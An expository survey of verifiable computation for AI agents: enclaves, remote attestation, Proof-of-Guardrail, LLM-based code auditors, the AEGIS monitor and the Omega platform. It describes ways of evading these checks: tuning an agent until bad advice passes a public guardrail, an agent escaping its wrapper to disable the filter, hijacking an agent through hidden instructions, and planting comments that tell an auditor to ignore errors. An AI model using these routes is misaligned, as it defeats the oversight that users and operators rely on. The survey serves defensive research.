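# Verifiable computation for AI agents: trusted execution environments, remote attestation and optimistic verification

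## What an agent's user cannot see, and two ways to check it

Verifiable computation is the field of checking work that ran on somebody else's computer. One of its newer subjects is the AI agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly and acts through tools such as web requests, payments or code. Most users do not run the agent themselves. An operator runs it, on its own or rented machines, and the user sees only what the operator sends back. If the operator is dishonest, the user may never find out, because the replies can look the same as an honest operator's.

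Two kinds of methods are meant to supply evidence. In the first, a processor signs a statement identifying the software the operator loaded into a protected part of the machine. In the second, users accept results by default, but anyone who doubts a result can re-run the work and dispute it. A dishonest operator then risks losing a deposit.

### A trading agent and four claims

Suppose a client gives $100,000 to a trading agent. The operator's website names the agent's language model, an open model whose weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its answers) anyone can download. The site also links to the source code of the surrounding program, which fetches prices and news, asks the model what to buy or sell, rejects any order above $10,000, and sends the rest to an exchange. Each evening the client receives a list of trades with the model's reasons for them.

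The client is taking four things on trust, and any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

The agent's code may differ from the code on the website. An operator could delete the $10,000 cap, or add a line that buys for the operator's own account a moment before buying for the client.

The agent may run a smaller, cheaper model than the one promised, or a version retrained to favour certain assets. Open models usually come with a model card, which lists training data, intended uses and test results. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches it. The client also cannot check the model by downloading a copy and comparing replies to the same question, because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

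The user also cannot see the agent's inputs, which include everything its tools return. Suppose the operator's price feed lists a thinly traded share at $50 while the market price is $40. The genuine program calls the genuine model and buys 200 shares for $10,000, which is within the cap. If the operator is the seller, it makes $2,000 more than it would have at the market price.

Finally, the client cannot see how the answer it receives relates to the run. An operator can run everything as advertised and then send a different answer. It can also run the agent twenty times and send only the answer it likes best, which is harder to rule out because that answer did come from a genuine run.

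### What a client can learn from the replies alone

Some providers seem to substitute one model for another, at least at the disreputable end of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls shadow APIs, resellers that offer commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without documenting where the requests go. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) The study found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and audited three of them directly, through 24 endpoints that were each advertised as serving a particular model. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies to chosen questions with those of known models. Three more deviated substantially from the official versions. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own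 API and about 37% through the resellers.

Little can be inferred from these figures about ordinary hosting companies, and Zhang and colleagues do not generalize them even to the other 14 resellers. They also treat a fingerprint that matches a different model as evidence of substitution, but not proof. An endpoint that passes one week may serve a different model the next.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) systematically evaluates three kinds of check for detecting a provider that advertises one model and covertly serves a cheaper one. The customer can only send queries and read the responses. Statistical tests on text compare replies from the API with replies from a trusted copy of the advertised model to judge whether both could plausibly have the same source. Benchmark tests compare the API's score on a set of test questions with the score the advertised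 model should get. The third check uses log probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and some APIs return the logarithms of those probabilities along with the text.

The text-based tests could not reliably distinguish the advertised model from a quantised copy, because their replies are so similar. A quantised copy is the same model with its weights rounded to fewer bits so that it costs less to run. A provider could also escape detection by diverting only part of its traffic to a substitute, or by recognising an auditor's questions and using the real model only for those. Log probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many providers do not return them. They also vary somewhat with the hardware and software running the same weights, so even an honest provider's will not match a reference exactly.

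If a client cannot detect that the operator has substituted a different model, the operator could supply one that behaves normally on everything except one share the operator wants to sell. A quantised model that trades just as well would matter less, because the client would lose a little value for money and probably nothing else.

Output tests have improved since. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test to withstand providers that reroute audit queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents an audit for mixing, tried on 16 models from 10 families, that also estimates what share of the traffic goes to the substitute. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives a more hopeful account of noisy log probabilities than Cai and colleagues do, finding that a simple test on averaged log probabilities,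 using requests for a single token of output, can detect small changes to a model. That method only detects change over time, though, so it would miss an operator that had served the wrong model from the first day.

Better statistical tests on a model's output cannot detect every kind of cheating. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which argues for auditing model providers by verifiable computation, gives the example of a provider that misreports how many tokens it processed. The text is identical either way, so no test on the text can detect the overcharge. The trading client has a similar problem. A perfect fingerprint of the model would show whether the operator ran the claimed weights, but the operator could still forge prices or trade ahead of the client.

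Cai and colleagues therefore turned to hardware, which can provide evidence of what a machine has loaded. Checking this evidence does not require telling two similar sets of text apart, and a provider cannot defeat it by recognizing the auditor's questions. The main alternative is cryptography that needs no special hardware, such as computing directly on encrypted data. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) report that this kind of private computation is 100 to 10,000 times slower, which they consider impractical for interactive use of large models.

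### Closing part of the machine to its owner

On an ordinary rented server, whoever controls the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read and alter everything the customer runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer meant to stay closed to the machine's owner and operating system.

Intel SGX isolates a single program, or part of one, in an enclave. The client then has to trust only a small amount of code, but developers have to write that code specifically for SGX.

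Intel TDX isolates a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual computer with a standard operating system. According to Intel, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with its own keys and blocks access by the hypervisor, the host's operating system and other virtual machines.

AMD SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines. It gives each one its own encryption key, which a separate security processor manages. The SNP generation added memory integrity protection, so a malicious hypervisor cannot restore old memory contents or rearrange them unnoticed.

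Amazon Web Services (AWS) Nitro Enclaves are small virtual machines split off from a rented server. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, they have no persistent storage, interactive access or external network. They can communicate only with the server they came from, and they do not depend on a particular make of processor.

An agent with a browser, a database and a few dozen software libraries fits more naturally into a confidential virtual machine than into an SGX enclave. The drawback, as Forough and colleagues note, is that more software has to be trustworthy, including an entire operating system. The products also differ in whom the client must trust. With Nitro, the evidence comes from Amazon's own hypervisor, so the client can rely on it against an operator who rents from Amazon but not against Amazon itself. With SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, the chip maker backs the evidence, even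 if the operator owns the machine. None of the four by itself covers a graphics processor, where large models usually run, so that processor needs its own attestation.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A locked area is useful to a client only if the client can tell that it exists and what is in it. Remote attestation lets the client check both from a distance, using standard cryptography.

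A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. Nitro uses SHA-384, whose output is 96 hexadecimal digits long. The hash of the code and configuration loaded into a TEE is called the TEE's measurement.

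A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed it and that the message has not changed since, even by one digit.

The client also needs to know whose key signed the statement. An operator could generate a pair of keys on a laptop, sign a statement that a secure TEE is running the published program, and send the client the public key. Certificates let the client detect this. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for a second key, that key may sign one for a third, and so on down to the key that signs statements about the TEE. A client who already holds the root certificate can check each certificate in turn. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, Amazon publishes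 its root certificate for download, with a fingerprint to compare it against, and the certificate has a lifetime of 30 years.

### Remote attestation, step by step

If the trading agent runs in a Nitro enclave, the procedure goes like this.

1. The operator loads an image file containing an operating system kernel, some start-up code and the trading program.
2. The Nitro hypervisor measures it. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists separate hashes for the whole image, for the kernel with its start-up code, and for the application. Further hashes identify the rented server, the access role assigned to it and, if the developer signed the image, the signing certificate.
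3. The program inside the enclave requests an attestation report. The hypervisor puts the measurements into it, adds the time and any extra data the program supplied, and signs the whole.
4. The agent sends the report to the client.
5. The client's software checks the signature, then follows the certificates up to Amazon's root, making sure that none has expired.
6. The software compares the measurements in the report with the ones it expected, and refuses to deal with the agent if they differ.

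If the operator starts an enclave in debug mode, the enclave produces a properly signed report in which these measurements are all zeros. The report is worthless, but software that stopped after step 5 would accept it because the signature is valid.

On a full virtual machine, measurement tends to happen in stages, with each stage measuring the next before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a device whose permanent memory measures the bootloader, which measures the kernel, which could then measure an application. If one stage skips this step, everything above it goes unmeasured, even if the underlying signature is sound.

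The same document names the parties involved, and most later work borrows its vocabulary.

| Role | Task | In the trading example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The machine running the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign honestly | Amazon, Intel or AMD |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever built the program and published its hashes |
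| Verifier | Checks the evidence against the endorsements and expected values | The client's software, or an outside service |
| Relying Party | Decides what to do with the result | The client |

One party can fill several roles. For example, a client with enough expertise can be its own verifier. Otherwise, the client can forward the report to a verification service, or the agent can obtain a signed result from such a service in advance and show it to every client. Either way, the client also has to trust the service. If the operator supplies the expected measurements, the client is only checking the operator's claims against each other.

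#### Fresh reports, and answers tied to them

A report remains genuine after the enclave shuts down, so an operator could run the correct program on Monday, save its report, and keep sending that report after switching to a different one on Tuesday. To prevent this, the client sends a nonce, a new and unpredictable random number, and requires it to appear inside the signed report. A report containing the nonce must have been signed after the client chose it. Timestamps would be less reliable here because, as Birkholz and colleagues observe, many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to rely on an outside one, which in this case belongs to the operator.

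A nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The measurements it covers may date from when the machine started, weeks earlier. Intel likewise describes TDX attestation as covering the software's initial state. If someone has since taken over the trading program by exploiting a bug, the measurement will not change.

A fresh report also doesn't show that any particular answer came from the enclave. To show that, the program has to include something in the signed part of the report that links the answer to it. Nitro reports have optional fields for a public key and for other data. The trading program could put a hash of its list of trades there, or it could generate a key pair inside the enclave, put the public key in the report, and sign every later message with the private key. AWS leaves the choice to the developers, who have to define a protocol that gives the guarantees they want. A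 client who checks the measurement without knowing how the program uses those fields therefore hasn't established that an answer came from the enclave.

#### Weights and inputs

Model weights are large files, often loaded after the TEE has started, so the first measurement may not include them. Cai and colleagues propose a scheme in which the TEE attests the inference program (the software that runs the model), and that program hashes the weights. If the model is open, the client can download the same files and check that their hash matches. With a secret model, the client could learn only whether the file has changed since an earlier check.

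Inputs are the weak point. Forough and colleagues depict a single agent in a TEE with outside tools, web services and storage beyond the attested boundary or only partly inside it. A Nitro enclave has no network connection of its own, so every price reaches the trading agent through a server that the operator controls. An encrypted connection from the exchange that ends inside the enclave would stop the operator from altering prices on the way, but it would not help if the published program takes its prices from a website the operator owns.

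Everything so far also depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and researchers have since used such possession to forge reports.

### From a measurement back to source code

The client wants to know whether the program rejects orders above $10,000, but receives only a hash of 96 hexadecimal digits. Forough and colleagues point out that attestation evidence is useful only to the extent that the reader can interpret the code identity in it. A reader can't interpret a bare hash, so someone has to connect it to source code that a person can read.

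A client can check that the attested hash belongs to the published program by building the program from its source and comparing the hashes. Nitro's build command prints the measurements of the image, the kernel and the application, so the comparison takes seconds. However, two builds of the same source often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Compilers and packaging tools often write dates, folder names and version numbers into their output, and a single different date changes the hash. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who uses the same source and tools gets a bit-identical file. Without a reproducible build, the client has to trust the operator that the hash belongs to the published program, because the attestation shows only that some unknown program is running in a genuine TEE.

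AWS offers a more convenient option: checking the certificate that signed the image instead of the image's hash. AWS recommends this for flexibility, since the check still passes after a software update. This works well for a company guarding its own enclaves, but poorly for the trading client if the certificate belongs to the operator, because the operator can sign any program it likes.

With reproducible builds, someone still has to read the source code. If the published source contains a clause that lifts the cap on Fridays, the attested program will lift it. Few clients will read the code themselves, so in practice they rely on an outside reviewer to read and rebuild it for every release, since each release has a new measurement.

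### Accepting first and checking on dispute

Optimistic verification needs no special processor. The operator publishes a result with a commitment to the program, weights and inputs behind it, and everyone treats the result as correct unless somebody objects within a set time, called the challenge window. The objector, or challenger, re-runs the computation and claims to have got a different result. A referee, usually with far less computing power than either side, then decides who is right. If the challenge succeeds, the operator loses some or all of the deposit it put up beforehand, its stake, which is known as slashing. For the trading agent, any outsider with the open weights, the published program and the recorded inputs could catch a swapped model or a missing cap, whoever owned the machine. But at least one outsider has to re-run the computation, and honest runs have to give the same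 answer, which they do not by default with language models. A forged price would pass, because the challenger starts from the recorded inputs. If the window is a day long, the exchange may have filled the order many hours before anyone shows that the agent should not have placed it.

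## Proof-of-Guardrail: showing that a safety filter ran

Remote attestation is most useful when the operator publishes the whole program, but many operators don't want to. A trading agent's prompts and strategy, for example, may be most of what its developer has to sell. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing only the guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls and replies and blocks whatever breaks its rules. The user gets evidence that a known filter ran on a particular reply, while the rest of the agent stays secret.

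Sahara AI's Proof-of-Guardrail project page describes a fictional product, ALICE Finance Copilot, advertised as giving fact-checked and unbiased answers. Its developer, who also operates it, has switched off the fact checker and instructed the model to promote ALICE stock. A user who asks whether to buy the stock gets an enthusiastic yes and cannot find out why.

### From private agent to signed reply

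The developer packs a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail and its settings, into an AWS Nitro enclave image with a small Linux kernel and some software libraries. The Nitro hypervisor measures the image as it loads. The wrapper takes in the private agent as a secret input only after this measurement, so the measurement does not depend on which agent the developer supplies.

The wrapper runs a local server inside the enclave, between the agent and its language model. The agent has no other model available, so its prompts, tool calls and replies must all pass through this server, which applies the guardrail to them.

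For each user message *x*, the wrapper *f* produces a reply *r*, computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and requests a new attestation report. The hypervisor signs the report, which contains *d* and the wrapper's measurement *m*. Anyone can read in the public code that *f* hashes the real message and the real reply, and *m* shows that the enclave loaded this code.

The user, who can work offline, then makes three checks.

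1. Verify the signature and follow the certificates up to Amazon's root. This rules out a report that the developer invented or altered.
2. Compare *m* with the expected measurement of the public wrapper. This rules out a wrapper with the guardrail missing, modified or set more loosely.
3. Hash the message and the reply, and compare the result with *d*. This rules out a reply that the developer wrote by hand or edited after the guardrail had passed it.

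For the second check, the project page has the user compare only Nitro's hash of the application. A careful user would also compare the hash of the whole image, because an altered kernel could interfere with the guardrail even if the guardrail's own code is unchanged.

The third check is weaker in the version that Jin and colleagues deployed as a Telegram bot. In that version, the agent requests a report by calling a tool, and the report commits only to the reply. An operator could ask the agent about a broad index fund, receive "Yes, that is a sensible choice", and send this to someone who had asked about ALICE stock, and all the checks would pass.

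The agent in this version also writes its answer twice, once in the request for a report and once in the chat, and the two can differ. In the paper's sample conversation, the agent says the report contains the exact response above. The chat response reads "You should not put the entire $20,000" into a new token, while the text in the report begins "No. Do not put the whole". The advice is the same, and the difference may only be an accident of how the example was edited. Still, a user should rely on the text that came with the report and ignore any claim in the chat that verification succeeded, since any chatbot can print one.

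### What the tests measured

Jin and colleagues tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and talks to people on messaging platforms, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. The guardrails they tried were Llama Guard 3, an open model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a fact checker that extracts the claims from a reply and searches the web for evidence on each.

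| Step | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply, same questions | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply, same questions | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

The added time, 25% to 38%, comes from encryption and from the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic. Producing a report takes a further 98 milliseconds and checking one takes 5. The percentages are rough because reply times vary widely. For the 38% figure, the standard deviation in the enclave is 1,663 milliseconds, about twice the difference between the two averages. The enclave lengthens a fact check from about 16 seconds to 20, but a user who finds 20 seconds too long would probably find 16 too long as well.

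The price difference is larger. A Nitro enclave has to hold all its software in memory, so the agent needs a server that costs $0.192 an hour, whereas OpenClaw alone can run on one that costs $0.0104 an hour. Over a 30-day month, that comes to about $138 instead of $7.50. The difference would matter little to someone managing $100,000 for a client, but it might matter to a hobbyist running a free chatbot.

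Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a random byte of the report, or the reply shown to the user. Verification detected the code change in all 10 runs and each of the other changes in all 100 runs. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect exactly these changes, so a miss would have meant a bug. The simulations are a reasonable test of the software, but they don't include jailbreaking the guardrail, an agent trying to break out of the wrapper, resending an old report, or attacking the hardware. A dishonest developer who understood the system would target what the report does not cover instead of altering the guardrail, the report or the reply.

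### The models run somewhere else

GPT-5.1 runs on its provider's machines, and the agent reaches it through an API. The measurement covers the code that sends the request. This code can require a particular certificate from the provider, which prevents the operator from redirecting the connection to a model of its own. No attestation covers the weights, however, so the user has to trust the provider to serve the model it names.

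The same is true of the guardrail's own model, which seems to me the more awkward gap.

In the tests, the wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. A valid report therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from Llama Guard 3, but the report would look the same if a cheaper model had answered. Llama Guard 3 has only 8 billion parameters, so a developer could in principle run it inside a TEE, but GPT-5.1 is closed, so its provider would have to supply the attestation. Large providers mostly don't offer this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers API customers inference inside a TEE.

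Agents that call a closed model can at least prove which service answered. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) does this with Web Proofs, which are signed records of encrypted web sessions. An operator could normally edit a saved conversation with a provider before showing it to anyone. To prevent this, the operator and an independent notary run the encrypted connection jointly, and neither can complete it alone. The notary never sees the text but signs a commitment to it. The operator can later disclose parts of the conversation while keeping its passwords and prompts hidden, and the client checks those parts against the notary's signature and the provider's identity.

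A first message takes roughly 15% to 80% longer this way. The slowdown grows in long conversations because each request to the model resends all earlier messages. By the 32nd message, GPT-4o took 3.35 times as long as a direct call, and a small, fast Mistral model took almost eight times as long. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that takes prices from the public service CoinGecko and decisions from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It uses Web Proofs for the model and fetches prices through a proxy inside a TEE. The proxy is faster than Web Proofs but can read the data it forwards. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average.

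A client of such an agent would know that the prices came from CoinGecko and the decision from Anthropic, which rules out the forged price feed described earlier. However, the method assumes that the provider behaves as specified, so the client would not know which weights Anthropic ran. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not guarantee freshness, so an operator can reuse an old proof or show only the decisions it likes.

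### A filter that errs, in front of an agent built to pass it

The guardrail can make mistakes even if every model is the right one. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test data, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. Its F1 score on unsafe content, which combines those two kinds of error into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.56. Of the content it passed as safe, 13% was unsafe, which is probably the most relevant figure for someone holding a valid report. Loki caught 81% of false statements but also rejected 39% of true ones.

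A dishonest developer can make the guardrail perform worse than these averages suggest. The guardrail has to be public so that users can interpret its measurement, but this also lets the developer download it and privately test prompts until the agent's bad advice gets through. Every reply then still carries a genuine report. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users in this way, and warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community considers best practice. That should reduce honest errors, but it may do less against deliberate evasion, since a developer can practise on a well-known filter as easily as on an obscure one.

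Some guardrails are simple rules, like the trading agent's $10,000 cap, which blocks a $30,000 order however the request is worded. The developer could get around the cap by splitting the order into four, but a client can see that weakness by reading the rule and can ask for a daily limit as well. If the guardrail is an 8-billion-parameter classifier, nobody can find its weaknesses just by reading it.

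The private agent might also escape the wrapper. It runs in the same enclave as the guardrail and the service that requests reports, but the measurement does not cover it. If the agent could execute its own commands there, it might switch off the guardrail or obtain a signed report for text the guardrail had never seen. In *ClawGuard*, the announcement of the software, Jin therefore makes its assurance conditional on "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave" and calls the system a research prototype. The paper proposes letting developers inject only prompts and other material that cannot execute. This would help a great deal, but it would exclude any developer whose secret is code. The wrapper would still need to be free of exploitable bugs, because the agent's tools have to run somewhere.

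### Letting a program read the private code

These gaps reflect a general objection to attestation, that attested code can still behave badly. If the code is private, outsiders cannot read it to check, and the client learns only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

One option is to have a program inspect the code on the client's behalf. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) recommends running a language model inside a TEE to check the agent's private code for backdoors, known vulnerabilities and unsafe components. The code never leaves the TEE, which signs the verdict together with a hash of the code. A client who later receives an attestation report with the same hash knows that the verdict applies to the agent now running.

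An auditor reads source code, but a measurement identifies the built program, so the client needs evidence that the two correspond. Imamura provides it with a second enclave. A builder program compiles the source and signs a statement linking the source's hash to the measurement of the result, and an auditor program signs a statement linking the same hash to its verdict. The client checks that both statements name the same source and build settings, and that the measurement matches the running agent's. The builder and auditor must be public, but the agent can stay private. Imamura's prototype implements only the auditing step, running a standard security scanner on a Python script inside an SGX enclave.

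*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scheme for models. A TEE runs safety benchmarks on a model and publishes signed results, and users can later verify that they are using the model that was tested.

Proof-of-Guardrail could not currently use any of this because its reports contain no hash of the private agent, so a client could not match an audit to the agent that wrote the reply. The wrapper would have to hash the agent when loading it and include the hash in each report, which looks like a small change.

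It is harder to establish whether the verdicts deserve trust. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested a language-model auditor on the published code of 21 computer science papers. The auditor could answer only true, false, unsure or error, so that the questioner could not extract the code bit by bit. A second program combined these answers into verdicts on five larger questions. Two of the five were about the paper: whether the code implemented it, and whether the results came from that code. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong paper, all 42 verdicts on these two questions were correctly no. The auditor also detected that the code in a draft of Rowstron's own system lacked query limits described in the text, so it would presumably detect a missing $10,000 cap.

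The other three questions were about whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers don't depend on the paper, yet 18 of these 63 verdicts changed between the two runs. (Rowstron gives the share as under 20%, which seems to include the verdicts about the paper.) Rowstron considers the changed cases borderline, and they may well be. But developers choose which audits to disclose, as Imamura points out, so a developer whose borderline program fails can run the audit again. Imamura would have clients prescribe the audit settings they accept. That stops developers from picking an easy audit, but they can still repeat the prescribed one until the program passes.

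Developers can also plant instructions to the auditor in their code, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that this cannot be prevented and relies on deterrence. The auditor logs a hash of every file it reads, and both sides sign the log, so a developer who cheats leaves evidence. But the client receives the detailed log encrypted with the developer's key, and would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to read it. The experiment only emulated the TEE. It also sent the code to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because smaller models that fit in an enclave are less capable. The auditor therefore relied on an unattested outside model, just as the agents it might audit do.

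*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), which proposed an auditor for private code earlier, describes what users get as only a "soft guarantee". That description still seems right, because such audits can probably find careless mistakes, but there is little evidence yet that they can find a backdoor whose author expected the audit.

### Checking actions against the job

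The other reply is to monitor what the code does rather than verify what it is. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which was designed for scientific computing clusters, where many users' agents share the same files and machines. It addresses agents that an attacker has hijacked, for example by hiding instructions in a data file. Such an agent runs its genuine code under a legitimate user's permissions, so measuring the code would not reveal the attack.

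Each agent gets a profile derived from its authorised job. The profile lists the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use, how much data it may send and which other agents it may share data with. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the agent's file accesses, network connections and program launches, and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. The verifier checks the summary against the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends the job, or ends it and revokes its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another to catch pairs in which one agent leaves data in a shared folder and the other sends it out.

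Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack three times each on a real machine, and AEGIS detected all of them, typically within half a second. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is a negligible part of a genomics dataset but enough to hold a typical secret cryptographic key of 32 bytes. AEGIS raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total.

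The perfect detection rate is not a reliable estimate for new attacks. In a separate controlled test, removing any one of four specialised checks let exactly one of the four attacks through, and a version that only checked file paths caught none. The checks closely fit these attacks, so an attack that none of them covers might pass. Li and colleagues say that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and that important deployments need a person to review the profile.

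A more basic problem for the trading client is that AEGIS assumes an honest operator whose agent has been hijacked, while the client is worried about the operator. Whoever controls the kernel also controls the monitor, and can sign summaries of events that never happened. Running the kernel and monitor inside a confidential virtual machine and attesting both might address this, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

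Even an honest monitor would detect only that the agent contacted the exchange, as it is supposed to, and not whether the order inside the encrypted connection was sensible. ALICE Finance Copilot could recommend bad stocks for years without violating a strict profile, because doing so requires no forbidden file, tool or address.

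## Omega: attesting the agent, its model and its GPU

A Proof-of-Guardrail report identifies the filter but contains no hash of the private agent, and the models run on other companies' machines. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a platform that also measures the agent and the model. Omega runs both inside a TEE that extends to the graphics processor (GPU). It returns each answer with a report that covers the agent, the model, the client's input and the answer. If the trading agent ran on Omega, its client could check that the published program and the advertised weights had produced tonight's list of trades. Omega has to load the weights itself, so it cannot attest models behind closed APIs.

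### Several agents in one virtual machine

Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them from one another inside it. The simplest design would give each agent its own machine, but Bodea and colleagues measured a boot time of about 18 seconds for such a machine, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 of them on one server. These limits make that design a poor fit for agents that start other agents in the middle of a task.

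The separation relies on a feature of SEV-SNP that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels. Software at one level cannot touch the memory of a more privileged level without permission. Omega uses three levels:

- Level 0, the most privileged, holds the trusted monitor. This small program sets up the other levels and keeps the measurements of what the virtual machine loads.
- Level 1 holds the platform software, which controls storage, network and GPU, and the orchestrator, which starts agents, passes their messages on and enforces policies.
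- Level 2 holds the agents, each in its own sandbox, and the service that runs the language model. An agent has no network access of its own and has to ask the platform for every outside call.

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the private agent shares an enclave with the filter that should restrain it. Omega places its policy checks one privilege level above the agent, so an agent that managed to execute its own commands should still be unable to reach them. However, the prototype does not have these levels yet, and Bodea and colleagues also ran their experiments without trusted boot, the start-up procedure that measures each component. From the time one switch between levels takes, about 0.01 milliseconds, they estimated that switching would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time, but nobody has yet tested whether the isolation holds. The trusted part is also fairly large, since the platform level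 contains a Linux kernel and an orchestrator written in Python.

### From start-up to a report on one answer

During platform initialisation, the processor measures the trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts. The monitor then loads the firmware, which loads the platform's kernel. The monitor records a hash of each, compares it with an expected value stored in the monitor itself, and stops the boot if they differ. Finally, the platform attests the GPU and opens an encrypted connection to it.

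Platform attestation happens when a client first makes contact.

1. The client sends a nonce.
2. The platform generates a key pair for a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret key over a line that others can read.
3. The platform requests an attestation report from the processor and supplies three items for it to include: the nonce, a hash of the new public key and a hash of the GPU's own report.
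4. The client receives both reports, the public key and the boot measurements, and checks them.
5. The client completes the key exchange. It now shares a key with this particular virtual machine, and encrypts its later requests with it.

Agent execution repeats with every request. The client sends a task, a policy and a new nonce. On first use, the orchestrator fetches the agent's code, the model and any adapters from a registry and measures them. (An adapter is a small file of extra weights that customises a model.) When the agent has finished, Omega measures what was new in this request and returns a report that covers:

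- the agent's code
- the model's weights
- the adapters
- the policy set by the agent's provider
- the policy sent by the client
- the client's input
- the result
- the nonce

Omega reuses the hashes it already has and computes only the missing ones, which Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. Their timings, averaged over 100 runs, show the benefit of this reuse.

| What Omega attests | When | Time |
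|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | Once | 8.3 s |
| Model | On first use | 15.6 s |
| Agent | On first use | 1.6 s |
| Input and result | Every request | about 0.2 s |

A client who sent 50 requests a day would wait about 21 minutes a day if Omega repeated the full attestation for each request. Differential attestation reduces this to about 36 seconds. It is sound only if nobody can alter the model in memory after Omega has measured it, so it depends on the isolation that the prototype lacks.

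The design also makes it harder for an operator to run the agent repeatedly and send only the answer it likes best. The client encrypts the request for the virtual machine, and the result is also hidden from the operator, who can only drop answers without reading them. This protection is lost if the client goes through the operator's website instead of connecting directly.

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. They used it to prove that if a client accepts the report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result for that request, and that an attacker on the network learns neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the processor's and GPU's reports are trustworthy, and it covers the protocol's design, not the prototype's code.

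### What the protection costs

Bodea and colleagues ran their main test on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as shopping and posting on copies of real websites. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a server with AMD processors and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Omega was 5% to 20% faster per turn than running each agent in its own confidential virtual machine. It was 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, which are lighter, neither of which has TEE protection. These figures exclude the time spent computing measurements.

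The GPU's confidential mode lowered the model's throughput by less than 3%. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger overhead for the same Llama model on an H200, a later NVIDIA GPU. Compared with an ordinary setup, the confidential one had a throughput overhead of 63% for single requests, falling to 35% for batches of 64.

The load probably explains much of the gap. Bodea and colleagues sent one request a second, and a GPU with spare capacity can keep up with that rate even if it runs slower. They also measured 31 milliseconds to the first token of an answer in Omega and 20 in a container, which fits this explanation. An operator with a busy service should probably plan for the higher overhead.

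### How a GPU attests itself

NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with the H100 generation but has published few details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works from patents, open-source drivers and experiments.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware. It then derives an attestation key from its secret and the firmware's measurements, and the built-in key signs a certificate for the new one.
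3. A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine collects the chain of five certificates. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 records, each with a hash of some part of the firmware or configuration. According to Schambach and colleagues, it also contains a nonce from the verifier.
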